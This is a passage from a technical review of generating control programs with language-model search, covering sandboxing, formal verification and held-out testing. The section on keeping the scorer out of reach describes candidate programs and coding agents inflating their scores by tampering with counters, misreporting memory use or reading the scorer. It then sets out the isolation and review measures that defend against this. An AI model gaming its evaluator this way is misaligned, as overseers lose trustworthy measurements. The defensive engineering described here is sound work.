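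| WebAssembly (Wasmtime) | 5.6 to 188 ms, depending on the program | 44 microseconds per loop | Fiasco and colleagues; Esper and colleagues |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | 30 ms if prepared, 94 to 96 ms from scratch | no control-loop figure | Fiasco and colleagues |

Memory may matter more than time on a cheap roadside computer. Esper and colleagues' program used 9.7 megabytes without isolation and about three times as much in either a container or WebAssembly.

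### A cycle of one second and a cycle of one millisecond

With one second per decision, every layer in the table is fast enough. An engineer could start a new container for each decision and still have 700 milliseconds left. Only STELP's worst case is a possible concern, because it would take more than half of that second.

One millisecond is a realistic cycle time for the fastest programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run pumps, valves and machines. *HAVE* (2026) gives the usual range for PLCs as 1 to 100 milliseconds. No sandbox in the table can start within one millisecond. Wang and Zheng can copy a prepared process in about 0.53 milliseconds, but that uses about half the cycle before the program has done anything. The sandbox therefore has to start once and stay running. The container then takes about 1 per cent of each cycle and WebAssembly about 4 per cent.

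The WebAssembly figure applies to compiled code. Seidler and colleagues collected earlier measurements on microcontrollers and found slowdowns from 1.14 times for code compiled in advance to 36 times for code interpreted instruction by instruction. A function that needs 20 microseconds would take about 23 when compiled and 720 when interpreted. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) reports a slowdown of 22 to 24 per cent on an edge device. *Lumos* (2025) found that interpreted WebAssembly was up to 55 times slower than a container, compared with 1.1 times for compiled code.

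A controller with a millisecond cycle can be fast enough on average and still miss a cycle, so its slowest response matters. In a 24-hour test in *Towards Deterministic Sub-0.5 us Response on Linux through Interrupt Isolation* (2025), the slowest response of real-time Linux took 72 microseconds, which is short enough for a millisecond cycle. Virtual machines look riskier. *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design based performance optimization methods in cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports that the intervals between a controller's messages had a standard deviation of 37 microseconds for a hardware PLC and 286 microseconds for a software PLC on a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The second figure is more than a quarter of a millisecond cycle. A filtered process on real-time Linux or compiled WebAssembly is therefore the better starting point for a millisecond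 loop, but the engineer still has to measure the slowest response on the actual device.

### During the search: keeping the scorer out of reach

A search runs hundreds or thousands of programs that nobody has read. Selection favours any program that can raise its own score, even if the model did not intend to write one that does. The scorer should run in a separate process from the candidate, and only measurements and answers should pass between them. In Dwivedula and colleagues' cache simulator, the generated code was part of the same program, so it could alter counters that were meant to be read-only.

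Passing messages takes time. Wang and Zheng measured a local network round trip at 20 microseconds without their sandbox and 55 with every message checked. In *EvoSignal*'s search scenario, the control code sets the phase at each of 12 intersections every 30 seconds for an hour, which makes 1,440 decisions. At 55 microseconds each, the messages add less than a tenth of a second. In a cache simulator that calls its rule ten million times, they would add about nine minutes. For simulators that call the rule this often, a better choice is to run the candidate as WebAssembly inside the simulator's process, or to have the model write in a restricted language as Dwivedula and colleagues do.

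The scorer has to take its own measurements of memory and time, because a candidate with separate memory can still report false figures. The caching rules that understated their memory use would have gained just as much if they had run in a separate process.

Coding agents need stricter separation because they can open files and run commands while they work on a candidate. EvoTrias, the system in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), protects its scorer in three ways. The prompt forbids the agent to read the scorer's code. Where the task allows it, the scorer runs as a separate service that returns only whether the program is valid, its fitness and some summary measurements. Software also inspects each tool call before it runs and blocks those that would read the scorer's files. Ai and colleagues report that letting the agent into the scoring inflated its scores. Only the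 separate service would still work if the agent ignored its instructions and found a command that the inspection missed.

Test data can also leak through the results. A candidate program has to receive the test cases to run on them, and it could print them or put them in an error message. *AgenticEvolve* therefore withholds printed output and full error reports from the agent. After a crash, the agent receives only the type of error and its location in the program, plus a short message if the scorer itself rejected the program. These rules restrict only what the search sends back. *AgenticEvolve* has no operating-system sandbox, so they do not stop a program from opening a file.

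*sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents on larger software tasks, uses some precautions that a search for control programs could copy. It adds the marking scheme to the container only after the agent has finished. It also stops any processes the agent left running, takes the grade from the grader's output instead of from a file the agent could edit, and compares the grader's hash with that of the released version.

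One undetected cheat can ruin a whole search, because the highest-scoring programs become the parents of the next round. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second agent to read each candidate after scoring and bar it from becoming a parent if it exploits the scorer. The second agent can catch tricks that isolation allows, such as answers written into the code, but only if it recognises them.

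Isolation adds little to the length of most searches. Starting a new container for each of Lei and colleagues' roughly 240 candidates would take 72 seconds in total. Loading software packages can take far longer. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), starting a container with three common Python packages took 17.4 seconds when the image was not yet on the machine, and 15 of those seconds were spent downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages. Restoring a saved copy of a process that had already loaded one of these packages took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Traffic candidates are not allowed to import anything, so they avoid this delay. The simulator and all its packages can stay loaded on the other side of the isolation boundary.

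### In operation: one frozen program

After the search, a single program remains, and engineers can read it. It is no longer being scored, so score inflation is no longer a risk. The main risks now are that the program takes too long to run, that someone replaces it, and that an attacker who gets into it can reach other equipment.

Time limits should come from outside the program. An interpreter that checks the clock between steps cannot interrupt one very long step, such as `9**9**9`, but the operating system can stop the whole process at any point. WebAssembly runtimes offer two other methods, which Fiasco and colleagues describe for Wasmtime. The runtime can count the program's instructions and stop it at a set limit, which is precise but slows the program down. Or it can check at intervals whether the host has signalled a stop, which slows the program less.

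Esper and colleagues tried the first method on two programs sharing a processor. One needed about 60 per cent of the processor's time. The other was supposed to use 20 per cent but suddenly began taking as much as it could, and both missed their targets. They then gave each program a fixed number of instructions for every 10 milliseconds and suspended it when it ran out. The first program returned to roughly its intended share. An instruction budget is also useful during the search because it does not depend on how busy the server is, whereas a limit in seconds could reject a good candidate because other jobs were running.

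Memory needs a limit too. Sandlock adds up the memory a program requests and ends the program if the total is too high. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for faulty code, but recommend the kernel's memory accounting for code that tries to use up the machine's memory. Whenever one of these limits stops the program, the fallback controller has to take over.

Engineers can sign the release to prevent the tested file from being replaced. They compute the file's hash, a short value that changes if even one character of the file does, and sign it with a private key. The controller then loads only files with a valid signature. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* uses part of this method, identifying a container image by its hash. Its recommended settings also make the file system read-only, withhold the token that would let the code send commands to the cluster, and run the code as an ordinary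 user with limited resources.

On a PLC, the program must also be isolated from the certified software around it. Seidler and colleagues explain that changing a PLC's built-in software undermines the guarantees from its original certification, so manufacturers often forbid it. A PLC designed to accept WebAssembly modules could load a new control program without changing its built-in software.

The program needs no network connection and no password for the signal hardware. As long as the code that turns scores into signal commands stays outside the sandbox, an attacker who took full control of the program could return bad scores but could not switch the lights directly. But Esper and colleagues' program exchanges messages with the base station over a local network, so they gave it six functions for opening and using connections. Each function of this kind adds to what engineers have to restrict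 and test.

### Testing the isolation

Isolation can fail if its settings are wrong. Anthropic reported in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) that a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 tests that run inside a sandbox to show what code running there could do. They cover exposure of sensitive information, manipulation of the file system, communication with the outside, and dangerous operations such as exhausting resources or gaining administrator rights. The riskier tests check whether the code has the necessary permission without carrying out the action.

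The tests were run on Dyff, a platform for evaluating AI systems that already ran untrusted code in containers with gVisor, blocked nearly all network traffic and limited resources. The sandbox stopped every attempt at outside communication and every dangerous operation, but the code could read environment variables that contained keys and internal addresses. This discovery led to a review of the configuration. On an ordinary research laptop, every attempt at outside communication succeeded.

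General tests like these cannot account for where a particular search stores its scorer. The people building the search can add a few hostile candidates of their own: one that tries to change a counter, one that looks for the test cases, one that never finishes and one that requests all the memory. If any of them succeeds, the search should not start. They should run again after every change to the container image or the simulator, since either change can reopen a gap.

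## Proving properties of a generated program

A test shows what a program does only on the inputs tried, which is why testing missed the memory bug in one of the cache programs described earlier. A proof covers every input, but only for the property being proved. Engineers can get such a proof by having the model write in a language that cannot express the fault, or by giving a finished program and a written requirement to software that checks whether the program meets the requirement.

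### Anvil: leaving the fault out of the language

In Vulcan, a system by Dwivedula and colleagues, models write decision functions in a language called Anvil, which resembles C++ with most features removed. A program may use numbers, arithmetic, if–else branches, loops with a limited number of iterations, and built-in mathematical functions such as `max`. It may not use pointers, arrays, recursion, unbounded loops or heap allocation (requesting memory while the program runs).

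The generated program is memory-safe because it has no arrays or pointers and does not manage memory. It therefore cannot read past the end of an array or free memory twice. Leaks cannot build up either, because the program cannot request memory or keep data between calls.

A program terminates if it makes a finite number of function calls and loop iterations. Without recursion, no function can end up calling itself, so every chain of calls ends. Every loop ends too. In the cloud-scheduling program that Vulcan found, for example, one loop checks 18 past records of whether a cheap machine was available and stops after the 18th, whatever the records contain.

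Nobody has to repeat this argument for each candidate program. The compiler rejects any code outside Anvil's grammar and translates the rest to C, taking under a second per function. The result runs as ordinary compiled code.

Anvil's guarantee of termination only means that a program stops eventually. Four nested loops of 10,000 rounds each would take almost four months to terminate at a billion rounds per second, so the process still needs a time limit. The listed guarantees do not include freedom from division by zero, and integer division by zero in C usually stops the process. Anvil programs also call functions outside the language, such as the listeners that store history for them. The guarantees hold only if all of those functions are also safe, so engineers have to review them separately.

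### The eBPF verifier: checking each program before it loads

eBPF is a mechanism for loading small programs into the running Linux kernel, where a memory error could crash the whole machine. These programs may use pointers, so the kernel cannot rely on omission as Anvil does. It contains a verifier that looks for a proof of safety for each program separately, and it refuses to load a program without one.

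*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji et al., 2026) describes how the eBPF verifier works. The verifier follows every path through the program, one instruction at a time, and records the possible values of each variable at each instruction. Suppose a program reads entry `i` of an eight-entry table, and `i` comes from a network packet. Because `i` could be any number, the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer puts the read inside `if (i < 8)`, and `i` cannot be negative, then `i` must be between 0 and 7 on that branch and the read is safe.

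The verifier also rejects safe programs when it cannot prove that they are safe. Zheng and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections and found that the source code was correct in 44 of them, or 19 per cent. In 18 of the 44, the compiler had turned the code into a form that the verifier could not analyse. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) counts 72 code changes in well-known eBPF projects that developers made only to get safe programs accepted. The developers of one caching program had to split it into seven pieces. Kernel researchers are removing some of the causes. In *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026), the standard verifier rejected five safe programs because it follows certain branches that can never run. A modified version accepted all five and took about 1.5 per cent longer. In a search, a false rejection loses one candidate,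 which is much less harmful than a crash.

The eBPF verifier checks only memory bounds, pointer validity, bounded execution and permitted calls into the kernel. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra et al., 2026) lists nine classes of bug that the verifier misses. In one network program, a function returned 2, which means "let the packet pass" at one attachment point in the kernel, but the developers had attached it at another point, where 2 means "drop the packet". The verifier missed the bug because it accepts any integer there. Two other programs leaked kernel addresses that attackers can use. The verifier is also a large program, with more reported vulnerabilities than any other part of eBPF.

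### How often models get code into the kernel

In earlier work on congestion control, Dwivedula and colleagues had a model write 100 candidate programs for the kernel. The verifier accepted 63 at the first attempt and another 19 after the model had seen the error messages. The most common errors were floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel forbids, and missing checks for division by zero. The accepted programs then ran on an emulated link of 12 megabits per second. Although all of them had passed the verifier, their use of the link ranged from 23 to 98 per cent, and their average queuing delays ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds.

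Schedulers, which decide which task runs on which processor core, are a harder assignment. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, asked the coding agent Claude Code to write a simple one from an empty folder. One of three attempts worked, after 33 minutes and at a cost of $6, and for some workloads it was slower than Linux's own scheduler. By November 2026 the acceptance rate looked much better. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, gave GPT-5.5 a fixed project layout and a list of valid kernel functions, and had it write complete schedulers of a few hundred lines. In a selection of their cases, the system made 69 attempts:

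| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| failed to compile or to pass the verifier | 12 |
| ran, but missed the performance target | 33 |
| accepted | 24 |

Eighty-three per cent of the attempts were safe enough to load, but fewer than half of those did what the designers wanted, so the verifier is no longer the main obstacle in this work. The count somewhat overstates success, because the table includes the successful run wherever a case had both a successful and an unsuccessful one.

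A scheduler can speed up a favoured program by starving everything else, so MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if background work also keeps a set share of its normal throughput. The 2025 system by Zheng, Hu and colleagues adds a separate analysis for starvation and unfairness, followed by a trial in a small virtual machine.

Zhang, Bagheri and Xu (2026), in *Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control*, used the same distinction in their scoring. A program scores 20 per cent if it compiles and 40 per cent in total if it also passes the eBPF check. The other 60 per cent comes from tests on emulated networks, with 20 each for giving a video stream enough bandwidth, leaving enough for other users and slowing down when packets keep getting lost. Their experiments used models from 2024.

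When the verifier rejects a program, its error message is of limited help because it points to the instruction where checking stopped, not the earlier place where the proof was lost. Zheng, Ji and colleagues tested three models on 75 rejected programs, and the models repaired between 0 and 37 per cent of them in one attempt. A tool that traced the proof back to where it was lost raised the best model's repairs from 28 to 38. The researchers did not test the leading closed models, which may do better with the raw message.

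Rejecting a program does little harm during a search, but a lot in a live system that needs a new policy immediately. *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) avoids rejections at run time by verifying a whole library of scheduling policies when the system starts. The model then only selects a policy by its number. Switching policies takes about 920 nanoseconds, and an invalid number has no effect.

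### Model checking: a tank valve in two lines

Unlike Anvil and the eBPF verifier, a model checker takes both a program and a requirement stating what the program should do. Model checkers are the usual proof tool for industrial controllers (PLCs), which repeat a fixed cycle called a scan: they read the inputs, run the program once and update the outputs.

Suppose a model writes the following code for a tank's inlet valve in Structured Text, a Pascal-like language common on PLCs.

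```
IF high THEN valve := FALSE; END_IF;
IF start THEN valve := TRUE; END_IF;
```

The input `high` is true when the sensor reports a full tank, and `start` is true while an operator holds down the fill button. The output `valve` is true when the valve should be open. It starts false and keeps its value between scans unless a line changes it.

The requirement is that the valve must never be open while the level is high. As a formula:

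G ¬(high ∧ valve)

G means "at the end of every scan, in every possible run", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations. The checker assumes that the inputs can change in any way, and works out which combinations the program can reach:

| `high` | `start` | `valve` after the scan | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | closed, as before | met |
| no | no | open, as before | met |
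| no | yes | open | met |
| yes | no | closed | met |
| yes | yes | open | violated |

The last row is the counterexample. The tank is full while the operator holds the button, so the first line closes the valve and the second opens it again. Swapping the two lines fixes this. The last row then ends with the valve closed, the other four stay as they were, and the formula holds in all five. Since the program cannot reach any other state, this proves the formula for every sequence of inputs, however long the PLC runs.

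Real programs have far more states. If a 16-bit level reading replaces `high`, the same two lines have 262,144 combinations, and every timer multiplies that number. Model checkers such as nuXmv therefore describe large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) names PLCverif, from the particle physics laboratory CERN, as the most mature open-source tool for PLCs. PLCverif has been in production since 2019, translates Siemens code for several model checkers and offers ready-made requirement patterns, so engineers don't have to write formulas like the one above.

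### What models achieve with PLC compilers and checkers

The first systems to connect language models with these tools date from 2024. In LLM4PLC, a model writes Structured Text and receives errors from a syntax checker and nuXmv, while an engineer guides the process. Agents4PLC divides the work among several agents and uses PLCverif. Their successor, AutoPLC (2024), targets particular manufacturers' dialects and repairs code using the manufacturer's compiler messages.

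Two studies compare these systems on common tasks. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, tested their own system against the three older ones with seven models. They used 117 small tasks with 607 formal requirements, and 65 larger tasks in which the new code had to fit into an existing plant project. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 301 tasks and eight models. They ran each program beside a reference program and compared all outputs after every scan. Their own system, CycleGen, writes five candidates, repairs those that fail to compile and selects one with tests that the model wrote beforehand.

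| Method | Compiled (301 tasks) | Correct at every scan (301 tasks) | At least 80% of requirements proved (117 tasks) | Compiled (65 plant tasks) | Behaviour score out of 100 (65 plant tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the added tools | 84.9% | 74.6% | 55.3% | – | – |
| LLM4PLC | 90.5% | 74.4% | 30.2% | 58.7% | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 72.3% | 62.9% | 62.4% | 81.5% | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 88.2% | 76.3% | 63.9% | 71.2% | 30.3 |
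| SemaPLC | – | – | 72.6% | 89.4% | 52.2 |
| CycleGen | 94.9% | 83.3% | – | – | – |

The figures are averages over all the models in each study, and the best models do better. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC reached 82.1 per cent on the 117 tasks. On the plant tasks, all its programs compiled and the behaviour score was 65.4. This score measures the average share of output signals that matched a reference program, not the share of programs that were entirely right.

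The second column comes closest to what an engineer wanted, because two PLC engineers reviewed the requirements and the reference programs together. However, its results come from testing, and the typical task has only 15 scans. The third column's results come from proof, but its threshold is lenient. Each task has about five requirements, and a program can violate one of them, even one about the valve, and still count as a success.

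In both studies, many programs that compiled were wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a shift register, a row of four bits that should move along by one place when a signal arrives. If the bits are 1111 and a 0 comes in, the result should be 0111. GPT-4o's program copied the new bit into the first place, then the first into the second, and so on, so the result was 0000. A later reset hid the error. Of 157 wrong programs that Chen and colleagues examined, 98 had the right outputs at the final scan.

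An example from Tu and colleagues resembles the tank valve. In a coking plant, a controller needed a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. The Agents4PLC program compiled, but its second assignment overwrote the first when both conditions held. SemaPLC's first draft gave 2,500 in both cases. SemaPLC detected the error by running the code with a simulated low flow, then repaired it. After any edit, SemaPLC discards all earlier results and repeats the checks, because results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

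None of this shows how much the model checker contributes. Chen and colleagues ran the older systems without their model checkers, because the published versions lacked usable requirements or the software to connect them. SemaPLC uses a checklist, a compiler and trial runs while it writes code, but no model checker, yet it did better than Agents4PLC when Tu and colleagues judged both with PLCverif. It was also faster on the small tasks, taking 71 seconds against 454, largely because Agents4PLC waits for its model checker.

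A proof can also be about something other than the delivered code. According to *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark that connects generated programs to simulated plants, LLM4PLC's model checker examines a plan that the language model wrote in the checker's notation. Nothing guarantees that the final Structured Text follows it. Agents4PLC derives its formal model from the code, which is sounder but often too slow. On 69 of 100 tasks, the program compiled but verification ran out of time. In 55 of these, the last check was on the range of a number.

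Timers are also a weak point. Of the programs SemaPLC delivered, 32 used a standard timer, and PLCverif reached no verdict on any of their 174 requirements. Tu and colleagues count a missing verdict as a failure, so the third column understates some programs' results. A newer tool, ESBMC-PLC+, models timers and counters scan by scan, according to *ESBMC-Arduino*. Until such tools are more widely used, an engineer whose program must hold a valve shut for ten seconds may get no proof that it does.

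### When the requirement is wrong

A model checker compares code with a formula, so a mistake in the formula can make the verdict wrong. Tu and colleagues used 117 tasks from Agents4PLC, and PLC engineers who audited them found defects in 43. Some requirements had wrong constants, contradicted each other or set thresholds that the task description did not support. Others were tautologies. "The valve is open or closed" is true of every program, so proving it does not show that the code is correct. Tu and colleagues revised 53 tasks before they compared any systems. Success rates that others measured on the original set partly reflect agreement with faulty requirements.

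The risk is greater if one model writes both the code and the requirement. Suppose the model wrongly believes that the operator's button overrides the level sensor. It then writes the faulty version of the tank program and adds this requirement:

G ((high ∧ ¬start) → ¬valve)

The formula requires the valve to be closed whenever the level is high and nobody is holding the button. Every row of the table satisfies it, including the one in which the tank overflows. The checker therefore reports a proof, even though the code and the requirement contain the same error.

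Having the model write its checks in a separate conversation only partly helps. CycleGen does this before any code exists, so the model can't fit the checks to a particular program. Chen and colleagues point out that the same misunderstanding can still appear in both the checks and the code.

A requirement can also be correct but incomplete. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025), a verifier compared 1,260 generated programs with a formal version of the user's request. It accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones. The 70 incorrect programs it accepted made up about a fifth of all accepted programs. A few of them did more than the user had asked. They were supposed to reboot a machine if necessary but always rebooted it, which the formal request did not rule out.

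The usual solution is to have someone else write the requirements. An engineer who knows the plant can derive them from its hazards before seeing any code, and can write them with PLCverif's patterns without training in logic. A model is more likely to repeat its own mistake than an engineer is to make the same one. But both can misread an ambiguous sentence in the plant's documentation, so independently written requirements also need review.

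Engineers can test requirements by trying them on programs that are known to be bad. Take a program with the single line `valve := FALSE`. It never fills the tank, and it satisfies the original requirement perfectly. If the checker accepts it, something is missing, in this case a second requirement:

G ((start ∧ ¬high) → valve)

The second formula requires the valve to open when the operator presses the button and the tank is not full. The repaired program satisfies both formulas, but the useless one fails the second. Checking formulas against bad programs also exposes tautologies, because no program can fail them.

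Dasu and colleagues reduce the need for requirements in two other ways. Their system Heimdall, which translates eBPF programs from C to Rust, checks conditions that every correct program must meet whatever its purpose. For example, a program must fill in every byte of a record before sending it out of the kernel. Heimdall also uses the original program as the requirement, and tries to prove that the translation always behaves identically. It succeeded for 109 of 115 programs. Where the two versions differed, the original was sometimes wrong. Heimdall found nine such bugs, and the original programs' developers have fixed eight. Comparing with the original suits translation and clean-up work, but is little use in a search for a better traffic controller, where the new program is supposed to behave differently.

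### What the formula assumes about the plant

The proof for the tank assumes that the value of `high` is correct. If the sensor sticks at "not full", the proof remains valid while the tank overflows. The variable `valve` is only a command, so a valve that takes eight seconds to close keeps filling the tank during that time. Engineers can add both effects to the model, and the checker will then find new counterexamples, which may lead them to add a second sensor or lower the threshold. Each addition to the model is another assumption about the equipment and makes the proof slower to compute.

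A model of the surroundings can also allow too much. For the driver waiting to turn left in the earlier traffic example, the natural requirement is

G (waiting → F green)

where F means "at some later time". Applied to the simple program that counts waiting vehicles, a model checker would return that example as an endless loop. A better scoring formula would not solve this, because programs limited to the traffic measurements on Lei and colleagues' whitelist have no memory, and if traffic may arrive in any pattern, the counts can stay the same forever.

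The engineer could prove the requirement for the simple program by assuming that the other queues are sometimes empty when it makes its choice, but the proof would then guarantee the driver a green light only if real traffic behaves that way. Or the engineer could add a maximum wait as a runtime limit and prove the requirement for that rule alone. That proof would not depend on traffic or on anything the model wrote, so it would still hold after the next search replaced the program.

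## Testing on conditions the program was not selected on

Even if an engineer has proved that every driver eventually gets a green light, the program may still move traffic worse than a rule someone could write in five minutes. Only testing can show whether it does. The program's score from the search cannot replace a test, because the search chose the program for its high score.

When a search selects the program with the best score, part of that score is luck. Imagine a search that produces 200 programs for landing a spacecraft, each of which lands safely half the time. If every program gets ten trial landings, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will succeed at least nine times. The search would select that program, but it would still crash on about half of its later flights.

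### Building the test

Held-out scenarios remove the luck of selection from a program's score, because the program is scored again on scenarios that weren't used to choose it. If they differ enough from the search scenarios, they also show whether the program's rules suit only the search scenarios. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, measured how much this split matters. They simulated a steel mill that rolls a hot slab thinner in a series of passes. A program written by a language model sets the reduction in thickness, the waiting time and the rolling speed for each pass, and earns points for accuracy and efficiency.

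One study used a test set of 81 jobs, which varied thickness, grain size, temperature or the mill's limits, one at a time. The program that did best on a random half of the jobs scored 60.6 on the other half. When selection instead excluded every job that varied one of the four factors, such as temperature, the chosen programs averaged 58.1 on the excluded jobs. In a larger pool of weaker programs, the same change lowered the score from 53.3 to 48.0. A random split is easier, probably because most of its test jobs closely resemble a job used for selection.

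The test should also repeat each scenario with several random seeds. A seed fixes the simulator's random draws, such as when each car sets off, so using several makes it less likely that a program passes because of one easy hour of traffic. Small samples can mislead badly. Guo and colleagues scored each candidate for their simulated lander on ten flights. They report that their best program landed 70 per cent of the time and a neural network 60 per cent. If those rates also come from ten flights each, which the paper does not specify, the difference is a single landing. The neural network had the higher average reward, 214 against 144.

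Running several independent searches guards against luck in the search itself, because a second search with the same settings produces a different program. The best of the three methods that Guo and colleagues compared had an average reward of 66.6 over five searches, with a standard deviation of 56.1. Siboni and colleagues ran 52 searches. The best program, which only one search found, scored 55.5 on the eight search scenarios, 35 per cent more than the 41.0 scored by a hand-written controller with three simple rules. The median search ended at 30.4, but many searches stopped early, and those that lasted 17 rounds had a median of about 40. A single search could therefore easily produce a program worse than the three rules.

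Reporting only the best search can also hide differences between methods. *EvoSignal* compares its own search with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve over three runs each. The best runs of all three methods scored nearly the same, between 0.3975 and 0.3977, but OpenEvolve's average was lower, at 0.3944, and its results varied six times as much as *EvoSignal*'s. For a city that can run only one search, the average and the spread matter more than the best run.

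Comparing a program with strong simple baselines helps show whether it did more than solve an easy problem. Checking its worst cases can reveal rare or concentrated harm that an average hides, like the driver stuck at the left turn. In the steel mill, the best program beat the three rules on average score across the 81 jobs, but it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, while the rules did so only 4 times.

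### A 15 per cent change in traffic

Lei and colleagues tested their routine traffic program and four other controllers on three held-out scenarios, using five seeds. The table gives the average delay per vehicle in seconds, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Held-out scenario | Generated program | Neural controller | PI-Light | MaxPressure | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 9.1 ± 0.6 | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 9.3 ± 0.8 | 14.5 ± 1.0 | 49.8 ± 1.6 |
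| V2 | 9.2 ± 0.8 | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 9.6 ± 0.7 | 13.9 ± 0.9 | 46.2 ± 1.4 |
| V3 | 9.1 ± 0.5 | 9.4 ± 1.5 | 8.8 ± 0.7 | 14.8 ± 1.1 | 51.5 ± 1.7 |

The generated program clearly beat MaxPressure by about five seconds, several times the variation between seeds. Five seeds are too few to rank it against the neural controller or PI-Light, because it differs from them by well under a second in most cases.

The program's performance also did not depend much on the scenarios used in the search. Its delay was 10 per cent higher on the held-out scenarios, but the delay under MaxPressure, which nobody had fitted to either set, was also 7 per cent higher. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from harder traffic.

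This is still a mild test, because the held-out scenarios only shift demand by 15 per cent on the same grid. Recorded traffic varies more. Of the three Jinan hours in *EvoSignal*, the quietest has 31 per cent fewer vehicles than the busiest, and in one Hangzhou hour the number of cars setting off per five-minute interval ranges from 203 to 1,146. The comparison with other methods was also limited. Lei and colleagues describe the neural controller and PI-Light as representatives of their kind, not as the state of the art, and PI-Light had only 16 rounds to search for its formula.

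Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they ran only one search for each program. The five seeds vary the traffic but not the search, so the small standard deviations in the table show only that this program performs consistently across those seeds. A city that repeated the search might get a better program or a much worse one.

### From Jinan to Hangzhou

*EvoSignal* (October 2026) reports a harder test, in which the program from its Jinan search ran unchanged on four other hours of traffic, two of them in Hangzhou. The program was compared with 12 reference controllers: three conventional ones (including MaxPressure), six neural networks and three language models that choose each phase at run time. The table shows waiting times in seconds.

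| Scenario | Vehicles | Best of 12 references | EvoSignal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 (search) | 6,295 | 43.24 | 34.31 | 20.7% |
| Jinan 2 | 4,365 | 38.25 | 31.71 | 17.1% |
| Jinan 3 | 5,494 | 39.99 | 33.28 | 16.8% |
| Hangzhou 1 | 2,983 | 36.83 | 29.59 | 19.7% |
| Hangzhou 2 | 6,984 | 61.70 | 31.32 | 49.2% |

The smallest and largest reductions both come from held-out scenarios. If the program had just memorised its search scenario, the reduction should have been largest there.

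The waiting time in this table is the average length of the current stop among all vehicles standing still at a given moment, not the total time a driver spends at red lights. A driver who stops three times for 20 seconds loses as much time as one who stops once for 60, but lowers this average. The program's code favours short stops because it multiplies the score of the current phase by 0.4 and the scores of all other phases by 0.95, which encourages switching. Travel times improved much less. They were 1 to 6 per cent shorter than under MaxPressure, and the program ranked between first and fifth against the 12 references.

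A second *EvoSignal* program, from a search that put nearly all the weight on travel time and queues, did better on those measures. It beat all 12 references on travel time, queues and waiting in its search scenario, and ranked first or second on each measure in the other four scenarios. A third search used the same weights with Hangzhou traffic. Its program ranked in the top three on every measure in both cities, and beat the program from the Jinan search on all three measures on Jinan 3. Its waiting time on the Hangzhou search scenario was 19 per cent lower than the Jinan program's, so the choice of search scenario has some effect.

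These results are the best evidence so far that a generated traffic program can work in conditions it was not selected on. In both cities, however, every intersection has the same four phases and three incoming lanes on each approach, and the same simulator, CityFlow, supplies the traffic. The tests included no intersection with five arms or a tram line. The figures for the reference controllers are also averages of three runs taken from earlier publications, while each generated program ran once per scenario.

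### 24,000 vehicles an hour

*EvoSignal* also includes tests of all the programs from its repeated searches, not only the selected ones, with artificial demand of 24,000 vehicles an hour in each city. This is nearly four times the demand in the search scenario. The table gives the average waiting time in seconds and the standard deviation across programs.

| Programs | Jinan 1 | Jinan, 24,000 vehicles | Hangzhou, 24,000 vehicles |
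|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSignal, default weights (3 programs) | 35.64 ± 1.52 | 197.02 ± 66.56 | 81.09 ± 28.48 |
| EvoSignal, travel time and queues (2 programs) | 41.64 ± 0.48 | 332.66 ± 104.67 | 312.72 ± 275.91 |
| Same weights, searched in Hangzhou (3 programs) | 40.44 ± 1.67 | 132.63 ± 39.22 | 103.72 ± 7.72 |
| ShinkaEvolve (3 programs) | 34.73 ± 2.15 | 115.79 ± 12.78 | 59.34 ± 8.86 |

The ranking of the methods changes under heavy demand. *EvoSignal*'s default search had a higher average score than ShinkaEvolve on the scenario used for the search, but with 24,000 vehicles, the ShinkaEvolve programs had shorter travel times, queues and waiting times in both cities. These tests did not include any of the 12 reference controllers, so it is unclear whether MaxPressure would have performed better than the generated programs.

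The second row contains the most useful warning. For two values, the sample standard deviation equals the gap between them divided by √2, so the gap is the standard deviation multiplied by √2:

- Jinan 1: 0.48 × √2 ≈ 0.7 seconds
- Hangzhou with 24,000 vehicles: 275.91 × √2 ≈ 390 seconds

The individual results can be calculated from the averages. On Jinan 1, cars stopped at a red light had been waiting an average of about 41.3 seconds under the first program and 42.0 seconds under the second. In Hangzhou's heavy traffic, the waits were about 118 and 508 seconds, respectively.

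Nobody could have predicted the failure in Hangzhou from the search score. The two programs scored about 0.339 and 0.337 on Jinan 1, a difference of half a per cent, and the published figures do not show which score belongs to the program that failed. Each program ran only once, so repeated runs might change the size of the gap.

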